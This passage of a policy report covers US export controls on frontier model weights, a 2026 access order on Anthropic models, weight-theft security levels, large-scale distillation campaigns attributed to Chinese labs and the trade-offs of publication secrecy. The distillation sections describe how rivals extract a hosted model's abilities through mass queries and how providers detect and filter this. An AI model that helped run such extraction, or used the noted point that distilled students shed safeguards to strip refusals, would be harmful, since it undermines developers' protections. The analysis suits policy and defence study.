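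The second of these claims is more doubtful. When a customer in Canada uses Fable 5, the weights stay on a server and the customer receives text. BIS used to advise that a company renting out computing power exports nothing, since it ships no goods, software or technology to the user (WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). Hosting a model looks much the same. The department could reply that working attack code is technology, but then the export would be a particular answer, and a licence for the whole model would be far too broad. The order's withdrawal left the question open.

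The order applied to Anthropic's staff because the deemed-export rule treats sharing controlled technology with foreign colleagues in the United States as an export. The regulations don't count permanent residents as foreign, so the rule mainly affects people on work visas. Chris McGuire, who worked on AI and chip policy in the Biden administration, told ChinaTalk that the administration exempted most controls on emerging technology from the deemed-export rule out of concern for American businesses. The 2025 rule on weights also didn't require a licence for certain permanent employees.

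The June order meant that some engineers at laboratories that hire internationally could not lawfully use a model they had helped build. But they still knew how they had built it. Controls on access to a finished model don't restrict that knowledge, which was probably worth more to a foreign competitor than two weeks of using the model.

| | Classification 4E091 | Order of 12 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
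| Subject | Weights of closed models above 10²⁶ FLOP | Two named models and all access to them |
| Who had to comply | Any exporter | Anthropic |
| How the government announced it | Published rule | Private letter |
| Foreign staff in the United States | No licence for certain permanent employees | Licence required until 26 June for Mythos 5 and 30 June for Fable 5 |
| Published weights | Exempt | Not affected |
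| What happened | Unenforced, removed in November 2026 | Obeyed the same day, withdrawn on 30 June |

The faster process gave companies less legal protection. Congress has exempted most decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute that people normally use to challenge federal agencies in court. Judge Fletcher objected to a similar lack of review in *Bernstein*, though a free-speech defence would be weaker for weights than for source code. A company that receives such a letter therefore has little choice but to obey and negotiate.

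### Review before release

Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which called for a framework for developers to voluntarily submit advanced models to the government before release. McGuire thought the Anthropic episode showed that the framework was really mandatory. On the day of the partial easing, another developer announced that it was, at the government's request, giving its newest models first to a small group of partners. It called this a short-term step while it worked with officials on a repeatable process.

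*SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that officials previewed the framework to Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies on 4 August. They said it did not apply to open-weight models, though they were considering extending it to cover them. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* reports that the White House had finished the framework but did not plan to publish it. It was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described the result as a de facto licensing system. Outsiders could not tell which models the framework covered, who was allowed to read it, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with other governments.

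Secrecy makes the scheme hard to defend as a licensing system, because outsiders can't check whether it has the clear standards, prompt decisions and judicial review that courts expect. A new company also can't tell whether its next model will need review, while the large laboratories that attended the briefing can plan for it. Some of the contents are worth hiding, such as the exact tests for dangerous cyber abilities, because a hostile developer could use them as a target. That reasoning doesn't apply to the list of covered models or the time limit for a decision.

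### Open weights cannot be withdrawn

Officials review models that a developer can withdraw after release, but they exempt open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 within hours and later restored it with stronger safeguards. If it had published the weights on 9 June, the letter would not have affected copies already downloaded, and their holders could have trained the safeguards away.

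Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only at the right chokepoints. One is the moment before publication. Another is the supply of chips for running a model at scale, since someone who has downloaded a model can serve a few users on one server but needs a data centre to serve millions. Restricting chips does little against someone who needs only a few copies, for example to search for flaws in one hospital's software.

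The administration may have left open models out for several reasons. Tech Brew suggests that it wants American companies to release more of them, after Chinese ones drew attention. Export law also excludes published information, which gives the administration weak legal grounds to act after a release. And an American review would not bind the Chinese companies that publish many of the strongest open models, although China's own draft controls on AI know-how might eventually bind them.

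Rivals' open-weight models also limit what American companies can achieve by keeping their weights closed. According to National Law Review, a US government testing centre judged DeepSeek's V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the frontier in May 2026. In July the centre found GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, comparable overall to an American model released about six months earlier. Also in July, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 topped a major coding leaderboard ahead of Fable 5, though a single leaderboard is weak evidence. On these figures, guarding a frontier model's weights keeps its abilities exclusive for about half a year, until a rival's open model roughly matches them.

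A half-year delay can still be valuable. If a new model is unusually good at finding software flaws, defenders can use that time to find and fix them, which is presumably why the first organisations to regain Mythos 5 were those that defend critical infrastructure. Heim and Pilz make the same argument for chip controls, and it applies in the same way to weights. But the delay only helps if defenders have access to the models during it, and the June order took the models away from them too for the first two weeks.

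### Protecting the file

Controls on export or access do not prevent theft. The standard reference on weight theft is the RAND Corporation's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. It lists 38 ways to steal weights, from bribing employees to tampering with hardware, and defines five security levels by the kinds of attackers each should stop.

| Level | Attackers that the defences should stop |
|---|---|
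| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable state hacking agencies |
| SL5 | The highest-priority operations of those agencies |

In 2024, RAND advised AI laboratories to keep model weights on a small number of systems, give fewer people access to them, and harden the software through which employees and customers use a model. It concluded that SL5, its highest security level, was not yet achievable and would probably require help from national security agencies. At the time, no public model was much use for hacking. The incentive to steal weights has since grown a great deal, and attackers can now use capable AI systems to help steal them.

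Protection of model weights has improved, though it is hard to say by how much because most descriptions of it come from the companies themselves. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it put into effect a stricter security standard, which included limits on how fast data can leave the systems holding the model's weights. Such limits protect weights well because the files are large. A terabyte would take about 93 days to leave through a channel restricted to one megabit per second, which gives the security team a chance to notice.

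The company also said that state programmes that specifically target it and sophisticated insiders were among the attackers the standard did not cover. That puts the standard somewhere around SL3 and well below SL5. The military intelligence services that Lutnick named in his letter are among the attackers it is least likely to cover. If one of them had stolen the Mythos 5 weights, it would have had a permanent copy without safeguards, whereas Anthropic could have cut off its access through an ordinary account.

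Few American rules require companies to protect model weights better. Since January 2026 a California law has required the largest developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights, but it sets no minimum level of security. The AI Diffusion Rule would have done somewhat more for weights stored abroad. Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* describes its security conditions for companies storing advanced models in riskier countries. Those conditions disappeared with the rest of the rule. Mandatory security standards would have fewer side effects here than the other controls, since they don't stop customers from using a model or researchers from publishing. They would be costly for the companies, and inspectors would need access to some of the industry's most sensitive systems.

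### What the two attempts suggest about controlling weights

The strongest argument for controlling weights is practical. Only a handful of companies can train a frontier model, so the government can reach them all with a few letters, and each company knows exactly which file to protect. Anthropic complied on the same day. The NSA had no such advantage when it tried to slow the spread of cryptography, because the important ideas fit into short papers that anyone could copy. Controls on weights also barely affect university research, because universities don't train models above 10²⁶ FLOP.

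But the June order tested a control on access, which is much harder to divide by nationality than a shipment of chips. A person in Ohio can share an account with someone in Minsk. Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, argues more generally that export controls on software and data have historically fared far worse than controls on physical goods. A narrower order would be workable if companies verified identities before granting access, as banks do. But identity checks would also make the models less convenient for every legitimate customer and require companies to hold passport data on millions of people.

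Allies reacted badly to the order. At the G7 summit in June, at a lunch with Trump and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, President Macron warned about a United States that "from one day to the next can turn off the switch". He said this would hurt the American companies as well as the economies that build on their products. McGuire complained that Canadians could not use the models while loopholes still let Chinese companies obtain the chips used to make them.

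Customers who share Macron's concern can switch to Chinese models. According to National Law Review, these models handled about 61% of the tokens in mid-2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models. The order can't have caused most of that share, because the share had grown before the order and price explains a good deal of it. But a few more such orders could plausibly increase it, which would leave Washington with less influence over the models that foreign companies use.

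The department's latest rule moved back towards controlling hardware. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the November rule that deleted 4E091, began to require licences for chips that data centres abroad use to provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Previously those companies could often rent chips that they were not allowed to buy. A licence is now needed once the rented computing power passes 12 million units on the bureau's scale, roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A company just under the limit could still repeat the pre-training of DeepSeek's V3 in about five months, compared with the less than two months that DeepSeek took.

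WilmerHale doubts that BIS has clear authority over this kind of remote access, for much the same reason that lawyers doubted the Anthropic order. BIS previously supported a bill to give it that authority, but Congress has not passed it. Still, the chip rule is published, with a numerical threshold and a public comment period, and affected companies can read it before they have to comply.

Keeping a model's weights secret also does not fully prevent competitors from benefiting from it, because anyone with an ordinary account can collect a hosted model's answers and train another model on them.

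## Distillation: copying a model's abilities from its answers

Distillation copies a model's abilities from its answers and requires neither its weights nor its training recipe. Since 2025, American AI labs and the US government have accused Chinese companies of using it on a huge scale.

### How distillation works

A strong model, the teacher, answers many questions, and a developer trains a second model, the student, to reproduce the answers. Training adjusts the student to reduce

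*L* = −Σ log *q*(*yₜ* | *x*, *y₁* … *yₜ₋₁*)

where *x* is the question, *y₁*, *y₂* and so on are the tokens of the teacher's answer, and *q* is the probability the student gives each token after seeing the earlier ones. A token to which the student gave a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to *L*, and one at 0.9 adds only 0.11. A developer that owns the teacher can also train the student to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. Customers mostly see only the text.

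A teacher model can do more than supply answers to copy. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, explains that a teacher can also invent training problems, write out its reasoning, and remove errors from existing data. It can also grade the student's attempts during reinforcement learning. Grading is most useful when no simple program can check the result, for example when the student has rewritten a large piece of software in another language.

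Most distillation is uncontroversial. Companies use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models, as DeepSeek did with R1. OpenAI sells tools that let business customers distil its models for their own use, and the Allen Institute for AI used distillation for its open model Olmo 3.

The accusations concern distillation done without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) defines illicit distillation as a covert, industrial-scale campaign to extract a model's abilities and replicate them without authorisation. CNAS's term "adversarial distillation" is narrower in one respect, because it covers only copying for a foreign adversary or for companies under that adversary's jurisdiction. An American start-up that secretly copied Claude on an industrial scale for its own use would meet Anthropic's definition but not CNAS's.

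### What the laboratories alleged

The first accusations were against DeepSeek. According to Just Security, Microsoft researchers in 2024 saw people allegedly linked to the company taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's service. After R1 came out, the White House AI adviser David Sacks said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. V3's training data contains text written by OpenAI's models, but this doesn't prove the claim, because such text is also common on web pages.

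On 12 February 2026, OpenAI told the House committee on China that DeepSeek was still trying to "free-ride" on American laboratories, the Taipei Times (2026) reports. Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gave the first detailed figures, and more followed that year.

| Published in 2026 | Accuser | Accused | Alleged scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | DeepSeek | over 150,000 exchanges |
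| February | Anthropic | Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million exchanges |
| February | Anthropic | MiniMax | over 13 million exchanges |
| June | Anthropic | Alibaba | nearly 29 million exchanges, 22 April to 5 June |
| September | Anthropic | Alibaba | over 151 million exchanges, May to July |
| September | Anthropic | Moonshot AI | over 23 million exchanges, May to July |
| September | Anthropic | DeepSeek | over 12.1 million exchanges in 14 days of July |
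| September | Anthropic | Z.ai | over 3.4 million exchanges, June and July |
| September | OpenAI | A core group linked to Moonshot AI | related activity across more than 15,000 users |

ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Largest AI Distillation Attack to Date* (2026) summarises the letter to senators that gives the June figure. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) gives the September figures for Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai. The two Alibaba figures cover overlapping periods, so adding them could count the same activity twice.

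The counts also mix different activities. Anthropic says that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Xiaomi fed their own users' conversations into Claude and kept the answers as training data. According to Infobae, Moonshot's customers received replies from Claude while believing they were using its Kimi models. If so, the copying also exposed the private data of people who never chose to use Claude.

On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency named six Chinese AI companies in an advisory: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* quotes the agencies as calling distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies build models. The agencies also said that DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million leaves out the cost of distilled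 data. They judged that the distillation campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", but did not allege that Beijing directed them.

### Replies and evidence

The Chinese embassy in Washington called the White House's version of the charge "pure slander", PC Gamer reports. Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation. None of the six companies answered The Next Web's questions about the advisory. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, quote Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese company SenseTime, who argued that distillation is standard practice and that Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder". Anthropic later accused seven laboratories, including SenseTime.

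Anthropic described its evidence but did not publish the underlying records. It linked accounts to companies through network addresses, payment patterns and details attached to requests. It says this evidence led to specific DeepSeek researchers and matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also detected MiniMax's campaign before the company released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

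Outsiders could check very little of this. The accusers compete with the accused, and Anthropic also campaigns for chip controls, which it says distillation undermines. But several American companies and three agencies have made similar claims, so large-scale collection of answers probably happened. There is much less evidence of how much the Chinese models depended on it. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, which favours sanctions, concedes that the public record does not show how central distillation is to any one laboratory.

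The newest allegation has the weakest evidence. According to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*, anonymous sources told The Information that both companies relied heavily on Astra's answers to train their latest models. Nobody has published records that would confirm this, and similar answers from two models do not prove copying.

### How much ability transfers

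Public experiments show that distillation can work very well when the student is already capable. In January 2025 DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model in two ways. The version trained only with reinforcement learning scored 47.0% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, and the version trained on examples from R1's data scored 72.6%. R1, which is about 20 times larger, scored 79.8%.

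Even a tiny amount of data can help. Muennighoff and colleagues, in a 2025 paper on a model called s1, trained another 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 questions with reasoning written by Google's Gemini. The training took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100s. On the same examination, which has only 30 questions, the model's score rose from eight correct answers (26.7%) to 15 (50%). The base model must have had much of the necessary mathematics already, and the examples mostly taught it to reason for longer with what it knew.

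An earlier study found much less transfer. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande and colleagues (2023) trained models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. The models mainly learned ChatGPT's style. Human raters thought they were about as good as ChatGPT, but in tests of specific skills they closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT on tasks that were rare in the training examples.

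Anthropic's internal research, by contrast, found that a distilled model can gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects. This could be consistent with the 2023 result, because written-out reasoning is more useful for training than short chatbot answers, and today's student models start from much stronger base models. But Anthropic summarises its findings in a few sentences, which is too little detail for outsiders to check them.

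Distillation mostly doesn't transfer the teacher's safeguards, however. A student can learn to write attack code without learning to refuse requests for it, so its developer has to train the refusals separately. Distillation also reveals nothing directly about the teacher's architecture, training data or failed experiments.

Nobody has measured how much distillation contributed to any particular Chinese model's abilities. CNAS explains that this would require training the model twice, with and without the copied data, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. Chinese models do relatively well on coding and science tests and worse on abstract puzzles. This pattern is equally consistent with learning from American models' answers and with companies concentrating on the skills that customers pay for.

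### The compute a copier still needs

CNAS cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute that the 16 million exchanges alleged in February contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. One pass through that text would take a model like V3 between 4 × 10²² and 10²³ FLOP, or 1% to 3% of V3's pre-training compute. At the same length per exchange, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would contain 1.4 to 3.8 trillion tokens, and one pass would take about 10% to 25% of V3's pre-training compute. A pass would take less if the companies discarded part of what they collected.

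Learning from the answers therefore takes little compute, but the copier first needs a strong base model, and distilling from answers doesn't remove most of the compute needed to pre-train one. Reinforcement learning with a borrowed grader also takes compute, since the student has to generate all the attempts itself. The copier saves mostly because the teacher's owner supplies the chips that generate the examples, and because the copier can skip some of the experiments and human-written data it would otherwise need.

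The volumes also make the case against DeepSeek look weaker than CNAS suggests. DeepSeek accounted for under 1% of the February exchanges, or roughly 1.4 to 3.8 billion tokens, which is less than the 6.4 billion that Epoch AI estimated for R1's whole set of fine-tuning examples. CNAS argues that even a one-third share of the February tokens would exceed that set "by orders of magnitude", but a third would be 8 to 21 times as large. R1 also came out a year before the accusation. The figures for MiniMax in February and Alibaba in September are better evidence that copied answers could have mattered.

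Some of what Alibaba allegedly obtained was closer to know-how. Anthropic says Alibaba also used Claude to build its training infrastructure and reinforcement-learning tasks and to research model architecture. A rival can do this with an ordinary coding assistant, and the assistant's provider would find it hard to distinguish from any other customer's software work.

### Responses and what they cost

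Contracts are the oldest defence against distillation. OpenAI's services agreement forbids customers, with some exceptions, to use its outputs to develop competing models. A company can close the account of anyone who breaks such a rule, but it will struggle to collect damages from a Chinese competitor that signed up under false names. CNAS thinks some of the conduct is probably criminal under American law because it involved fraudulent credentials. Rules against training on outputs can also worry legitimate researchers. The academics who built s1 trained it on Gemini's reasoning, and a strict provider might treat a strong open model as a competitor.

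Technical defences seem to work better. CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial* reports Anthropic's claim that new filters cut the extraction of reasoning by 90% to 99%. Anthropic also banned tens of thousands of accounts. It conceded that it had not yet faced a very sophisticated and persistent attempt to defeat the filters, so the improvement may not last.

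Measures against distillation also affect legitimate customers. Some developers had to update their software, and Anthropic says its filters wrongly block fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests. Since 24 September it has charged for blocked requests in areas where errors are that rare, so a customer may pay for a mistaken refusal. The company says it also gave up significant revenue. It had already tightened checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the kinds of account that copiers most often abused. A professor who runs a benchmark sends thousands of similar questions about one skill, which can look much like distillation.

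Besides better detection and intelligence sharing, the three agencies made a more troubling proposal, that providers should subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers without telling them. The Next Web objects that an ordinary customer wrongly suspected of copying would get worse answers and have no way to know. The harm to researchers could be greater, since they might publish false conclusions about the model. The agencies advised providers to inform legitimate researchers, but providers would have to know who those researchers are.

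The administration's formal response began on 23 April 2026, when Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, signed the memorandum NSTM-4. It commits the administration to sharing information with AI companies, developing best practices and exploring ways to hold foreign companies accountable, but it imposes no penalties. A day earlier, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had unanimously approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. The bill would give the executive branch 180 days to identify the companies responsible and would create a public list. Officials would then decide whether to restrict exports to those companies, and the president could freeze their assets. After the committee vote, the bill still needed to pass the full House and the Senate.

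Just Security calls industry's worries about the bill legitimate. American cloud companies would have to screen customers for links to listed laboratories, and asset freezes would raise hard questions for American businesses that have built products on Chinese open-weight models. American laboratories share less information about copiers than they could because they fear breaking antitrust law, and CNAS and Just Security both want the government to issue guidance that allows such sharing. Better detection would conflict with privacy. Amazon's cloud service, for example, promises customers that it won't share their inputs and outputs with the companies whose models it hosts.

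Export law is awkward to apply to distillation. The June order on Anthropic's models left open whether answering a foreign customer's queries is an export. CNAS understood the rules to mean that it isn't. In that case, putting a Chinese company on an export-control list might not stop an American company from answering its queries.

### Controlling who can ask

Governments that want to restrict know-how usually focus on publications and model weights. Distillation gives them a third thing to control, which is access to the running model. Laboratories can still keep an architecture or a way of coordinating thousands of chips secret, because a model's answers reveal little about either. It is harder to protect training that teaches a model to reason or use tools, because the results appear in every answer the company sells. OpenAI and others therefore hide most of their models' written reasoning.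 This denies copiers the best material, but it also makes it harder for customers and safety researchers to see how a model reached its conclusion.

Access controls also have to cover every provider of comparable models. According to IBTimes UK, the sources for the Astra allegation said that Anthropic's stricter defences had pushed the Chinese laboratories towards OpenAI. Once a copier publishes its own weights, other developers can distil from that model without dealing with an American company, and sanctions against the original copier would not reach them.

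Keeping a model off general sale avoids most of these problems. Anthropic reported in September that it had seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or its predecessor, Mythos Preview, which only approved customers could use. But those customers were a small group, and a laboratory that limited all its models to approved customers would lose most of its income. Delaying general release would lose less income and give defenders access before copiers. But most universities would be among the last to study each new model, unless the laboratory or the government approved them too.

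## Restricting publication while a rival publishes openly

Most of the secrecy and controls described so far affect American laboratories. Those laboratories have published less since 2023, while several Chinese companies have released the weights of their best models along with papers on how they trained them. An American limit on publishing would widen this difference because it would not apply to the Chinese companies.

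The division between closed American models and open Chinese ones isn't complete. Alibaba offers Qwen3-Max only as a hosted service, according to Epoch AI's data, and OpenAI, Google and Nvidia have released weights for some smaller models. Meta used to release the weights of its best Llama models, but Epoch AI lists its 2026 model, Muse Spark, as available only as a hosted service.

### Papers, downloads and users

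China now leads in published research. *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the annual AI Index from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, reports that China produced 41 of the 100 most-cited AI papers in 2024, up from 33 in 2021. CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S* reports, from the same index, that China produced 17.8% of the world's AI papers in 2024 and received 20.6% of the citations, compared with 7.3% and 12.6% for the United States. Those shares imply that the average American paper received about 1.5 times as many citations as the average Chinese one.

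Citations measure contributions to the public literature, so they miss anything American companies discovered and kept to themselves. The United States still leads in the models that Stanford HAI's AI Index counts as notable, with 59 in 2025 against China's 35. The full chapter in the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives 50 and 30, nearly the same ratio.

Chinese companies lead more clearly in open-weight models. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked downloads of about 1,500 of the main open language models on Hugging Face. By March 2025, American models had 177 million downloads and Chinese models had 97 million. Chinese models took the lead in late July 2025, and by March 2026 they had 1.15 billion downloads, compared with 723 million for American models and 163 million for European ones. Alibaba's Qwen family accounts for 942 million of the Chinese total.

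Download counts are a poor measure of use. Automated testing systems repeatedly download the same small models, and models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about three quarters of downloads. But a company that downloads a model once and serves it to a million customers adds only one download to the count. The totals also depend heavily on which downloads are included. Alibaba claims more than 3 billion downloads for Qwen in six months, according to Fortune (2026), over three times what Lambert and Brand counted for the family since 2023.

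A better sign of influence is which models other developers choose to build on, since adapting a model takes deliberate work. Chinese models were the starting point for 10% of new adaptations in November 2023 and 70% in February 2026. The most popular papers on Hugging Face also come largely from the Chinese developers ByteDance, DeepSeek, Tencent and the Qwen team, according to Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem*.

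American businesses use these models too. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) describes a November 2026 report by two House committees. Measured in tokens, 60% of American requests on OpenRouter in August 2026 went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its own coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and Airbnb runs its customer-service agent on Qwen.

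The committees warned that OpenRouter's figures could greatly understate the use of Chinese models, because they leave out companies that run the models on their own servers. But OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers who shop around between models, so the figures could overstate Chinese models' share of all American AI use. Airbnb told Reuters that its AI "runs overwhelmingly on U.S.-origin models" (*Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*).

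### How far open models trail

Epoch AI used its Capabilities Index to measure how far open-weight models lag behind the best models overall. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model then available and found the most recent date on which no model was significantly better. The average lag was four months, or 8 points on the index. An earlier analysis, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found a lag of three months.

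The estimated lag depends heavily on the phrase "significantly better." Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out in April 2026. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier, but the uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap, so the two models can count as level under this method. When Epoch AI instead required an open model to score strictly higher than the closed one, the average lag rose to six months.

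Tests of particular skills show similar or longer lags. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites the UK AI Security Institute's estimate for cyber abilities, and Epoch AI lists its own later results in *Open-weight models*.

| Test | Date | Lag of the best open models |
|---|---|---|
| General index, counting near-ties | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
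| General index, requiring a higher score | January to May 2026 | 6 months |
| Cyber abilities, UK AI Security Institute | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs | September 2026 | about 7 months |
| Cyber abilities, Epoch AI | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The true gap may be larger than Epoch AI's estimate of four months. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers work harder to raise public scores, and that closed laboratories don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the gap is almost twice what public tests show. Doubling Epoch AI's estimate would give eight months, the lag that a US government testing centre found in May for DeepSeek's V4 Pro.

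For many customers, a lag of this size may no longer matter much. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, write that nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work, but that Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that earn Anthropic its money.

None of these figures shows how much of the lag comes from American secrecy. Chinese laboratories also have fewer chips, and companies on both sides choose when to release a model. If the chip shortage explains most of the lag, American laboratories could publish more without losing much of their lead.

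### Reasons to restrict alone

The main reason for a leader to withhold its methods is that publishing them lets followers skip many of its experiments, which use most of the development compute. Followers already catch up with less compute. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came within two points of OpenAI's GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index less than six months after GPT-5's release. By Epoch AI's estimates, it used about an eleventh of the training compute, although the figure for GPT-5 is speculative. Moonshot may have saved compute through published methods, its own discoveries or distillation, and a limit on publication would affect only the savings from published methods.

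Secrecy also has fewer drawbacks when a rival publishes openly. American laboratories can read DeepSeek's papers whether or not they publish their own, so they can withhold their methods and still learn from Chinese results. This holds only while Chinese companies keep publishing.

The lead could also allow time for safety work. A laboratory that is six months ahead could test a model for three months and still release it first. Defenders could use the same months to repair software. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks for about $1,000 each. The fixes were already public but had not yet reached users.

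Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, want the United States to extend its lead over China, partly for this reason and partly to gain influence in international negotiations. But in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, they and their colleagues ask companies to return to publishing the general science of AI. They think most frontier companies in both countries already understand it, so publication would hardly change the balance between them. They would still withhold some details of new breakthroughs, especially where foreign companies have no comparable knowledge.

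That line is sensible, but a laboratory would have trouble applying it. It can't see its rivals' unpublished work, so it has to guess which of its findings they lack. It also has a commercial reason to treat every useful finding as a breakthrough.

### What restriction gives up

An American rule restricting publication would keep little out of the public record if Chinese laboratories published similar results, as DeepSeek did with latent attention and GRPO. The rule would mostly protect methods that only American companies had found.

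Restricting publication would also stop American laboratories from learning from one another. Fist and colleagues recall that OpenAI described GPT-3's architecture, training recipe and data in detail in 2020, and that Google published work in 2022 on how ability grows with compute, data and model design, which its competitors could apply immediately. Today each company has to rediscover such results, hire someone who knows them, or wait for a Chinese laboratory to publish them.

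Restricting publication might lead some researchers to leave the United States, or never come. Stanford HAI reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the country has fallen 89% since 2017, and 80% in the last year alone. Secrecy can't explain most of this, because the fall began before the laboratories became secretive. Unlike company secrecy, a legal ban would also apply to universities, where researchers who want to publish now go. Nobody has measured how many of them would leave.

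Users may also adopt the rival's models, and the people who build on a model tend to improve the tools around it. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that penalising open weights at home would give other countries the lead in open models. But this is an argument against limits on weights. A company can release a model and keep its training recipe secret, and customers will hardly notice. American open models can also win users. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super drew about 17 to 20 times as many downloads as Lambert and Brand's benchmark for models of that size.

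### A worked example

An example illustrates how much of a country's lead depends on cooperation among its own firms. Suppose researchers make 100 useful discoveries in a year. Side A has three firms that find 20 each and publish nothing. Side B finds 40 and publishes them all. Anyone who lacks a withheld result has an even chance of rediscovering it during the year. The numbers are only illustrative, though the 60–40 split is close to the ratio of American to Chinese notable models.

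B has its own 40 results and rediscovers half of A's 60, which gives it 70. If A's firms share their results privately, each has all 100 results and leads B by 30. If they don't, each has its own 20, B's 40 and half of the 40 that the other two firms found, for a total of 80 and a lead of 10.

If *r* is the fraction of withheld results that others rediscover, then:

lead with sharing = 100 − (40 + 60*r*) = 60(1 − *r*)

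lead without sharing = (60 + 40*r*) − (40 + 60*r*) = 20(1 − *r*)

| Rediscovered | B holds | Each A firm, sharing | Lead | Each A firm, not sharing | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40 | 100 | 60 | 60 | 20 |
| 25% | 55 | 100 | 45 | 70 | 15 |
| 50% | 70 | 100 | 30 | 80 | 10 |
| 75% | 85 | 100 | 15 | 90 | 5 |
| 90% | 94 | 100 | 6 | 96 | 2 |

If A's three firms don't share their discoveries, A loses two thirds of its lead whatever the rediscovery rate, because each firm's only advantage over B is the part of its own work that B hasn't rediscovered. Splitting the same discoveries among six firms would halve that advantage, from 10 to 5 at a 50% rediscovery rate.

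If everyone published, both sides would hold all 100 results and A would have no lead. At a 50% rate, each of A's firms gives up 20 results to be 10 ahead of B. Secrecy is therefore a poor choice for a country that mainly wants its own laboratories to advance quickly. It looks better to someone who wants AI to advance more slowly everywhere, because B also loses 30 results.

The example uses one rediscovery rate for everyone, which is probably its least realistic feature. Engineers at American laboratories change jobs and talk to one another, so A's firms may learn more than half of each other's secrets. If they learned three quarters, each firm would hold 90 results and lead B by 20. But B might also learn more than half, through distillation, hiring or theft. If A's firms still learned only half of each other's secrets, B would draw level by learning two thirds of A's results, and would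 lead by 85 to 80 if it learned three quarters.

Private sharing would also be hard to arrange, because of antitrust law and because each firm would be giving away the methods that distinguish its products. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* reports that the leading laboratories are asking Congress for an antitrust exemption, but only to cooperate against security threats such as distillation. Sharing would also let many more people see each secret, which would probably help B learn it. The lead of 30 is therefore closer to an upper limit than to a realistic estimate.

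The example also counts every discovery equally. One Transformer matters more than dozens of small improvements, so the lead depends heavily on who finds the few big ones. A method that helps only on very large clusters favors the side with more chips even after it is published, which weakens the case for hiding it. Rediscovery also takes staff and compute, which the example leaves out.

The number of discoveries also stays fixed, although researchers build on one another's work. Secrecy could reduce next year's discoveries for both sides, and by more for A if its researchers leave. If the researchers who make ten of A's discoveries a year moved to B, the lead would fall from 30 to 25 with sharing and from 10 to about 8 without it.

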